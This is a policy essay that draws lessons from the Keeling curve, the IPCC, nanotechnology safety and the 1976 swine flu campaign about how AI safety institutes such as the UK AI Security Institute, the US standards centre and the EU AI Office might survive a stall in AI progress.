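As a young researcher in California in the 1950s, Charles David Keeling found that air far from cities and forests almost always contained about 310 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. He wanted to know whether that level was changing. Roger Revelle, who hired him at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, preferred large surveys about once a decade, but Keeling wanted to measure continuously. With support from the US Weather Bureau, he set up an instrument on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958.

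Plants take up carbon dioxide in the northern summer and release it in winter, so the level at Mauna Loa rises and falls by about 6 ppm every year. The underlying rise over the 1960s was only about 9 ppm. Scientists who took one reading in the spring of 1960 and another in the autumn of 1970 would have seen a rise of about 3 ppm, or about 15 ppm if the seasons were reversed. Keeling could separate the seasonal cycle from the long-term rise within a couple of years.

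Keeling's carbon dioxide record nearly ended in 1964, when Congress ordered budget cuts and the measurements stopped for about three months. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* concludes that the programme would have closed if Keeling had not pushed hard to keep it going. His memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998), describes the fights that followed. Officials tended to see repeated measurement as routine work that a research agency shouldn't pay for, and in the 1970s and 1980s they tried to hand all of it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The Department of Energy rescued him, but at one point he had to promise two new discoveries a year from the data.

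Keeling defended the record partly by making discoveries with it. In the 1990s, for example, he used it to show that the growing season in the north was getting longer. He also argued that two separate programmes should measure the same air, because NOAA's might one day have problems of its own. In 2025 the White House proposed abolishing the NOAA office that runs that agency's measurements.

The Keeling Curve's fame did not secure its funding. Ralph Keeling took over the measurements after his father died in 2005, and had about $700,000 a year until the National Science Foundation stopped paying its share around 2010. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that he cut staff and carried on with about $350,000. That is less than Kosoy's two-person theory group spent in a year. He has since helped start a foundation for long-term measurements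 of many kinds, which Revkin describes in *A Vital Challenge*. The record now shows CO2 rising from about 315 ppm to more than 420, with several interruptions that are too short to hide the trend.

### An estimate without a date

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences what rising carbon dioxide would do to the climate. About ten scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C. Scientists call this eventual warming **climate sensitivity**.

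The range came from very little evidence, mainly two computer models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C. Syukuro Manabe, who built the first model, recalled that Charney had simply added half a degree at each end. Yet later assessments have changed the range little.

| Assessment | Range for a doubling | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
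| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

Scientists took 42 years to halve the width of the range by combining evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and the behaviour of clouds.

The estimate was hard to discredit because it gave the warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide without saying when the doubling would happen. This mattered in 1979 because the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes. The estimate's wide range was a drawback, though, because 1.5°C of warming calls for very different policies from 4.5°C, and politicians could cite whichever end suited them.

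### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, and scientists elected by the governments choose the authors, who work unpaid. Other experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

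Government delegates must then agree on the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters don't support, and delegates cannot rewrite the chapters. Consensus makes the summary hard for any government to disown later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014, for example, delegates cut several figures showing emissions for groups of countries sorted by income.

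The IPCC's central fund has usually spent less than 10 million Swiss francs a year, because universities and national institutes pay the authors' salaries. Other donors can replace a country that stops contributing, which should help now that President Trump has ordered the United States to leave the panel.

Disagreement between governments is a greater threat to the schedule. The last full cycle ended in 2023, and by October 2026 countries had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the next three main reports should appear. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) explains that some want all three in 2028, to inform a review under the Paris climate agreement. Others object that this would leave under three years for the work, since the panel chose its authors only in August 2025. Delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, ending between September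 2028 and July 2029. Under all four, at most the first report would be ready before the technical part of the review ends in June 2028, so the other two would probably come too late for much of the review.

On 4 December the IPCC's member countries agreed on a budget for 2027 but again postponed talks on the AR7 timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The budget allows the panel to keep working for at least another year while its members disagree.

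### Duties in law

The US Global Change Research Act of 1990 made climate research a routine job for more than a dozen federal agencies. It requires a joint research programme, a national plan and, at least every four years, an assessment of how global change affects the country. The government published five assessments, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2018 and 2023, but the four-year schedule required eight by 2023.

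The law still helped, because outsiders could sue to enforce it. When an assessment was late, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce it. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed nearly 400 people who were writing the sixth assessment, but the law still requires one by late 2027. Although an administration can ignore such a duty for years, only Congress can remove it.

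### The slowdown after 1998

The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific. Surface temperatures then rose slowly. In 2013 the IPCC put the trend from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05°C per decade, compared with 0.12°C since 1951. Of 114 model simulations, 111 had shown more warming from 1998 to 2012 than was observed. Critics of climate policy had been saying since at least 2006 that global warming had stopped.

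The warming trend depended heavily on the starting year. The IPCC noted that the 15-year trend starting in 1996, instead of 1998, was 0.14°C per decade. For the period since 1990, Skeptical Science gives about 0.15°C per decade, within the projected range of 0.10–0.35°C.

A rough calculation shows why 15 years is too short to measure a warming trend reliably. Suppose the true warming is 0.18°C per decade and natural variation moves each year's temperature by about 0.1°C, independently of the year before. The typical error in a 15-year trend is then 0.06°C per decade, so a measured trend of only 0.06°C per decade would be unusual but possible. Over 30 years, the typical error falls to 0.02°C per decade. Someone who picks the slowest 15 years from a long record will find warming well below the true rate.

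Scientists responded with dozens of papers, often using the critics' words "pause" and "hiatus". In 2013 Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie reproduced the slowdown by making a climate model follow the actual temperatures of the eastern tropical Pacific, which had been unusually cool. Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way found that one leading dataset had missed much of the rapid warming in the Arctic. In 2015 a NOAA team corrected for differences between ship and buoy measurements and found almost no slowdown. The chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed the team's emails. Other climate scientists, including John Fyfe, still thought the slowdown was real, though temporary. Record heat in 2014, 2015 and 2016 ended most of the public argument.

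The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, the historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2015 that scientists had adopted their critics' framing, which they called seepage. Slow and fast spells of warming are both normal, but only the slow one got a name and its own literature. They suggested several psychological causes. For example, scientists whom critics call alarmists may understate their case to avoid fitting the stereotype, or may overestimate how common doubt is because doubters are loud. In a related test, they showed economists temperature data presented as farm output. The economists judged it misleading to claim that the trend had stopped.

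The climate scientist Richard Betts replied that researchers had studied natural variation long before critics took an interest in it, and that explaining it is part of their job. The results partly support him, since the work improved temperature records and the understanding of the Pacific. Lewandowsky's point about language is stronger, because a scientist can investigate why warming was slow without calling it a "pause", which implies that warming had stopped.

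The episode also affected the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, which shows that a few slow years can mislead careful experts as well as their critics. The panel lowered the bottom of its range to 1.5°C in 2013, partly because of studies that used recent temperatures, then raised it to 2.5°C in 2021.

### The stolen emails of 2009

In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and keeping rivals out of journals. Several inquiries found no fabrication, though the university's main review criticised the scientists for not being open enough and called one graph misleading.

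Surveys differ on the damage. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, while trust in scientists on the subject fell from above 80% to 74%. Most of the lost trust was among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The recession and a cold winter probably contributed to the fall in belief, which recovered to 61% by June. Jon Krosnick of Stanford found no loss of trust. In his polls, the share of people who trusted environmental scientists at least moderately was 68% in 2008, 70% in 2009 and 71% in June 2010.

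The two sets of surveys used different questions and dates, so both could be consistent with trust falling briefly and then recovering. Either way, most Americans kept trusting the scientists, though the hostile minority had influence in Congress out of proportion to its share in the polls.

### Checking the old projections

Climate scientists eventually had a track record of forecasts they could cite. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened through 2017. By NASA's account, 10 closely matched the observed warming. Once the comparison accounted for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 were consistent with observations.

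This adjustment separates errors in a model's physics from errors in its emissions forecast. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade, on the assumption that the extra heat trapped by the atmosphere would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade. That is 0.5°C per watt, so if the trapped heat grew by only 0.4 watts, the model would imply 0.2°C per decade. If the world did warm by 0.2°C, the physics was right and only the emissions forecast was wrong. James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, overstated later warming by about half, mainly because its emissions forecast was too high.

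Anyone can redo this calculation, because the climate modellers published their assumptions in advance. That makes it different from explaining away misses, which Bouchard worried AI forecasters would do, though the two could look similar. Gavin Schmidt, a member of Hausfather's team, runs a NASA institute whose models were among those tested, but the team released its data and code. RealClimate (2019), a blog that Schmidt helped to found, concedes that the most accurate early projection, from 1972, was partly lucky.

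AI forecasters could do something similar by publishing one forecast of how much computing power developers will buy and another of what AI can do with it. If investors lost patience and developers bought less than expected, the second forecast could still prove accurate. Checking the climate projections took decades, however. In 1980, when Charney's report was new and politicians were deciding whether to listen, there was still little evidence to confirm a projection published in 1972.

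### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The latest threat is political. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which runs some of the most advanced weather and climate models. A judge ruled against the plan in June 2026, but Waldman (2026) warns in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already be done. Heltzell (2026) reports a second lawsuit in August in *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*.

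In early June the administration was also dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines*). By the end of the month Congress had stepped in to rescue it, according to Mulkey (2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). Former NOAA employees rebuilt a closed public climate website on their own (Neuman, 2026, *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump*).

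Congress has protected budgets better than the administration has protected staff and instruments. It kept NOAA's research office for 2026, and a Senate draft for 2027 again rejects abolishing it (Gerard 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The draft would give NOAA $6.2 billion, but it was not law in early December. Restoring a budget later also cannot recover the ocean measurements missed while sensors were gone. In *Cuts, evictions, and job losses*, Sobel (2026) still sees a threat to the whole system under which scientists, rather than politicians, have largely run American research.

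### Research survived while emissions rose

Climate science did very well at keeping its research going but much less well at preventing the harm it described. Fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, to about 38 billion in 2025.

One reason climate science lasted is that officials could treat research as a substitute for action. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences published a second, larger report that broadly accepted Charney's estimate but advised more study before any costly change in energy policy. Fossil-fuel companies could accept a research budget far more easily than a tax. Climate research may have survived partly because it threatened little while governments were not acting on it.

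The research did have some effect. Governments would hardly have signed the climate treaties of 1992 and 2015 without it, and the UN Environment Programme's projection of warming this century under current policies has fallen from 3–3.5°C to 2.8°C since the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for much of that drop, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to the scientists.

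AI safety could repeat this pattern during a long stall. Its institutes might keep their funding, publish every year and earn respect, while companies remained free to build whatever the next paradigm made possible.

### No Keeling curve for AI

AI researchers have no agreed quantity to track like carbon dioxide. They can estimate the computing power used in training, but better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. They can track benchmark scores, but harder tests are needed once models approach the maximum. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one series and is probably the closest thing to Keeling's record. But it measures ability, and nobody knows how to convert ability into danger the way Charney's group converted carbon dioxide into degrees of warming.

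A slowdown in AI would be harder to interpret than the slowdown in surface warming after 1998. Climate scientists knew roughly how much temperatures vary from year to year, and they could look for the missing heat in the ocean. If AI benchmark scores stayed flat for three years, researchers would have neither a long record of earlier fluctuations nor a physical law implying that progress had to resume.

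Access to evidence is also more limited in AI. Any country can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain, but a few companies hold the best evidence about AI, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw inside the company. An outside group could still run the same secret set of tests on every public model, year after year, and keep old models available for comparison. The Keeling record suggests that such a project should start before anyone is sure what it will show, have more than one funder, and have a second team elsewhere doing the same work.

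Several existing bodies partly imitate the IPCC, but a full equivalent for AI would be far too slow for the pace of progress in 2026, because the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete each assessment. If progress stalled, that slowness would do less harm, and governments might use the time to approve a shared account of the risks before progress resumed.

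## Risk fields that lost support

Asteroid research and climate science both lasted for decades, but people study them partly because they survived, so the features they share may not explain why they lasted. Suppose 40 small fields each work on a different future danger, 30 have a famous founder, and one in five survives whether or not it has one. Six of the eight survivors will then have a famous founder. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would credit the founders, even though they made no difference. Comparing the survivors with fields that lost support would reveal this mistake, which statisticians call selection bias.

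### Preparing for molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines small enough to build things from individual molecules. He later proposed desktop "nanofactories", in which tiny conveyors and arms would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points. The nanofactories could make powerful computers, medicines and materials very cheaply, and could also copy themselves. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Phoenix was most worried that countries would produce new weapons at that speed, and that a country about to fall behind would attack first. The better-known fear was "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the living world.

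Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in the same year as the book. The institute's safety guidelines grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, and it announced the first public version in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Under the guidelines, researchers would regulate themselves, as biologists had done with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. One rule prohibited artificial machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) was the sixth draft.

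Phoenix and Mike Treder started the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in 2002 to work on policy. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years. He expected some kind of international administration would have to control it. CRN later wrote eight scenarios for the following 15 years. ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution* reports that some experts thought nanofactories possible by 2020, though Treder called the 15-year time frame "arguably optimistic". *The slow road to digital matter* reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025, four years before superhuman AI. All of these dates have passed except 2033, the end of Phoenix's three-decade estimate.

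### How chemists and companies pushed the idea aside

By 2003 the US government had a large nanotechnology programme, mostly for new materials and electronics. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years. An earlier version of the bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists already knew this was possible. The New Atlantis reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented existing nanotechnology companies, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

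The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) still spent four pages on Drexler's proposal, so The New Atlantis was too pessimistic in thinking that this change made the study useless. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the study identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but said that nobody could reliably predict from them what such machines would achieve. The study recommended funding experiments. In 2015, GiveWell found that there was still no focused American effort to develop the technology.

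The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had become interested in nanotechnology by reading Drexler's book. Their exchange of letters appears in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers because they would position whole molecules, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes, and mechanical control would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and very few reactions would be reliable.

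Smalley finished by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had also been a leading advocate of the federal programme, and he worried that talk of danger would weaken public support for it. Scientists interested in molecular manufacturing began to face career limitations in the mid-1990s. Phoenix attributes this to widespread doubt that the technology was possible, and to a similar fear among leaders in the wider field that its supposed risks would lead policymakers to cut everyone's funding.

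Drexler's supporters may have made this worse. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, notes that they sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the attention and kept them out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the field much, because its technical claims may have been too doubtful to attract support. In a July 2026 update to the web page *Nanotechnology* (1995), a former believer gives more weight to the technical explanation, noting that even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up doing work much closer to ordinary chemistry. If rigid molecular machines had been easy to build, some of those researchers would probably have built them despite the hostility.

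### What was left when the technology did not come

In 2014 Phoenix estimated that the world spent about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing. The US nanotechnology programme's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion. The Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, while the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had helped write the guidelines, had $2,194.

Some of the people and organisations moved on to AI. Drexler worked on AI safety at Oxford, and the Foresight Institute now funds projects that use AI to advance science and safety, with nanotechnology as one of several areas. A few enthusiasts kept pursuing the original goal. The Nanofactory Collaboration calls a 2025 publication the first known attempt to fully describe an experimental route to a working nanofactory, 39 years after Drexler's book.

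The policy advice did not hold up well either. By 2014 Phoenix thought it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop the technology gradually and in public than for a government to develop it in secret. According to GiveWell's notes, this reversed his earlier position. He changed his mind without any nanofactory to learn from, which suggests that the early recommendations had little evidence behind them.

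Much of the decline was reasonable, since a danger that looks further away needs fewer people working on it. The experts GiveWell consulted thought that, barring a secret crash programme, anyone watching the research closely would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance. A few people could therefore keep watch, but they would need funding, and AI may shorten the warning time. Foresight Institute's *AI-first science* already invites proposals for automating nanotechnology research. If the proposed projects succeed, researchers may be working from guidelines that are 20 years old.

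AI safety would begin a stall in a much stronger position than nanotechnology safety did, because its researchers have working systems to test, not only designs, and some of their methods are already in use. The two fields are more alike in their politics, since in both, people who depended on funding for the technology had reason to treat warnings as a threat.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

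In early 1976 a new flu virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes their illness as mild, apart from one or two deaths, but the virus resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Experts thought a pandemic was due. One well-known virologist wrote that pandemics came every 11 years, but after 1968 the next generally recognised one came in 2009.

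The Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed enough vaccine for the whole population. It argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme himself, and Congress funded it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the budget at $137 million, but newspapers reported $1.9 billion because Congress had included the money in a much larger bill.

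Before the programme started, manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. In the autumn three elderly people died after vaccination at the same clinic, apparently by coincidence. Doctors then found more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people than expected. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after 45 million people had been vaccinated in ten weeks against a virus that had not spread beyond Fort Dix.

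One adviser had wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating the country would have taken about 48 weeks, and flu can cross it much faster, so this plan was riskier than it looks in hindsight. The original decision was also defensible in terms of expected deaths. If Guillain-Barré syndrome killed one patient in 20, vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 110 deaths. If a pandemic would have killed 100,000 people and the vaccine would have saved half of them, vaccination would have saved more lives than it took, on average, if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%.

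The programme's weakness was that nobody had decided what would make them stop it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed it for the next administration, criticised officials for not preparing to reconsider as evidence came in. David Sencer, who was the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran the programme, add that a president's personal involvement makes a programme harder to change. They still defend the decision, but their roles mean they are not neutral.

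Sencer lost his job in February 1977. The *New York Times* had already called the programme a "fiasco", and people still cite it as a warning against overreaction. The very public false alarm damaged careers and trust, but the CDC survived and pandemic planning continued. Before 1976, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, officials mostly planned only after someone had detected a new virus. The government produced its first national pandemic plan in 1978.

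### Money after outbreaks and between them

Congress has usually paid for pandemic preparedness in bursts. It provided about $6.1 billion when bird flu threatened in 2005 and 2006, $7.7 billion during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Zika money arrived seven months after the White House asked for it. In the meantime, officials used about $510 million from the Ebola funds to respond to Zika.

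Regular funding is a better measure of support between outbreaks. The table shows two federal programmes that expanded after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. The figures are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Emergency grants to health departments | Grants to prepare hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | $940 million | $515 million |
| 2020, set before COVID-19 | $675 million | $276 million |
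| 2024 | $735 million | $305 million |
| 2026, White House request | $0 | $0 |

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet these regular grants rose by only about a tenth in response. After inflation, health departments received less than half as much from them in 2024 as in the early 2000s. In 2022 the White House asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. In 2025 the next administration tried to take back about $11 billion in grants left over from COVID-19 and cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars of work on a bird flu vaccine. Congress kept the CDC's total budget for 2026 roughly level, although the White House had proposed deep cuts.

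Emergency money cannot easily replace regular funding. A health department can buy masks with a one-year grant, but it will struggle to hire and keep an experienced epidemiologist.

### Comparing the four fields

| | Legal mandate | Measurable target | Use to others | Dependence on one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defence | Yes, since 2005 | Find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres | Astronomy and human spaceflight | Low |
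| Climate science | Yes, since 1990 in the US | No single target, but a continuous carbon dioxide record | Weather, farming and ecology | Low |
| Nanotechnology safety | Only one-time studies | None | Very little | High, because the technology had to arrive |
| Pandemic preparedness | Yes, since 2006, though parts expired in 2023 | Vaccine for everyone within six months | Hospitals, seasonal flu and defence against bioterrorism | High in 1976, low since |

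Nanotechnology safety lacked all four advantages, so its decline doesn't show which of them mattered. Pandemic preparedness has had most of them since 2006, but its regular funding still fell. A mandate and a target therefore don't guarantee steady funding, as asteroid researchers also found after 2005. They may help a field survive at a low level, roughly as pandemic preparedness did, although recurring outbreaks may have helped it more than any law.

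Four cases are too few to settle this. Suppose a feature makes no difference, and each field has an even chance of having it. There is then a 1 in 16 chance that both stronger fields have it and both weaker ones lack it. Someone who compares ten such features has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern.

The two weaker fields are not a fair sample of failures either, because both left plenty of records and one still receives billions of dollars during emergencies. Fields that disappeared completely may have had mandates and targets too. A better test would start with an old list of dangers, such as those government advisers named in 1975, and follow the people who worked on each one, including those nobody remembers.

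## Which AI safety institutions could outlast a downturn

Nanotechnology safety had no legal mandate and faded, while pandemic preparedness had one and survived on shrinking grants. Most public bodies that work on AI safety lack a dedicated legal mandate, and several also depend on voluntary cooperation from AI companies.

### Five public bodies

The British budget in the table comes from DSIT (2025), the science department that runs the UK's AI Security Institute, and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

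| Body | Legal basis | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The AI Act of 2024 | Part of the EU's seven-year budget, which ends in 2027 | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned until 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed in 2026 | None of its own | $10 million a year | A small staff with no permanent head |
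| International AI Safety Report | None, since governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit | Britain provides the secretariat | About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Support from UN staff, whose budget the UN sets each year | 40 members on three-year terms |

**The EU's AI Office** is the hardest to abolish. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect in August 2026, and a crash in AI shares would not remove it. But the EU can weaken the law, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

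**The UK institute** has more predictable funding than most. DSIT planned the £60 million a year to "maintain current operations", but at 2% inflation it would buy 16% less in 2029/30 than £66 million did in 2025/26. The extra £120 million more than covers this shortfall. If the government spread it evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

Its access to AI models is less secure. The institute cannot compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days. A company short of money might also stop helping outside testers, because the help takes staff time and earns nothing.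 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in the country's rules.

The institute has already survived a change of governing party and the loss of a well-placed leader. In September, Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The Treasury announced the extra £120 million a month later. On 30 November, the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute (transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026)).

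Burnham also read MPs a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Such warnings make the institute prominent now but could embarrass it if progress stalls. However, the institute wrote that it remained "highly uncertain", so a few quiet years would not prove it wrong.

**The US centre** is in a weaker position than the British institute, with about an eighth of the budget, according to ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one left after a few months, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now fills in. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Some people think the move could bring the centre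 more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

Congress may make the centre more secure. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write it into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still provide the money each year, and asteroid researchers waited years for funding after Congress set their target in 2005. Obernolte is also working on a broader draft that would secure the centre but override many state AI laws, possibly including rules that companies already have to follow.

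The two international projects, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, review AI research much as the IPCC reviews climate research. They are cheap because most of the experts have other jobs. If Britain cut the AI Security Institute, the report could also lose its secretariat. The UN panel does not depend on one country, and the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But their terms end in early 2029. If progress stalled in 2027, governments would have to choose replacements after two years with little to review, and the panel would struggle to fill the annual report that its mandate requires, so reporting every three years would suit a stall better.

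### New names and new purposes

Both national institutes began in 2023 as AI safety institutes. On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He said this matched what the public expected. The change came three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so ministers may also have had the new American administration in mind.

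The American change followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to work with companies on voluntary standards, test foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation. In 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and NASA rushed to comply (Dinner 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Obernolte's bill would rename it again.

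The British institute lost little of its original purpose. In his letter, Kyle still treated AI models themselves as a possible danger, and the AI Security Institute continues to study alignment and whether people can keep control of AI. Both countries kept testing whether AI models can help with cyber-attacks and weapons, probably because governments of every party want this testing. A safety body could likewise survive a stall by concentrating on dangers that officials already recognise, though it might then drop research on the loss of control to AI first.

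The American centre's change of name matters less than the loss of its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing them, and Congress was asking why. NIST still publishes advice on methods, and on 24 November it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But a hospital can't learn from a guide to testing which model is safe to buy. An institution can therefore keep its staff and budget while the public loses much of the benefit.

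### Which duties would still matter

If AI stopped improving, people would still use and misuse the existing models, and many organisations would still be installing AI for the first time. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

| Duty | Value after a plateau |
|---|---|
| Testing systems already in use | High, because people keep finding new uses and new ways to attack them |
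| Recording incidents | Higher than now, because the same systems stay in use for longer |
| Setting security standards | High, because attackers can still use or steal existing models |
| Testing new models before release | Low, unless a new method appears |
| Measuring how far AI automates AI research | Low, although a small team should keep watch |
| Planning for an intelligence explosion | Hard to justify to a finance ministry |

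Incident records would become more useful after a plateau, because a hospital could keep one model version long enough to measure rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the hospital needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without a failure. At 1,000 cases a month, that takes two and a half years. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the hospital sees only 3,000 cases with each version and can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000.

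Someone has to collect incident records, though. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, according to the MPs' report. California's 2025 law and the EU's AI Act both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. In June, the US House science committee approved a bill for a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI.

Routine measurement programs have survived a drop in enthusiasm for AI before. NIST began testing speech recognition in the late 1980s and information retrieval in 1992, and continued through the second AI winter because researchers and agencies needed a fair way to compare systems. In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform that grades AI models on data reserved for the tests (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This kind of service can be justified without a forecast of AI progress.

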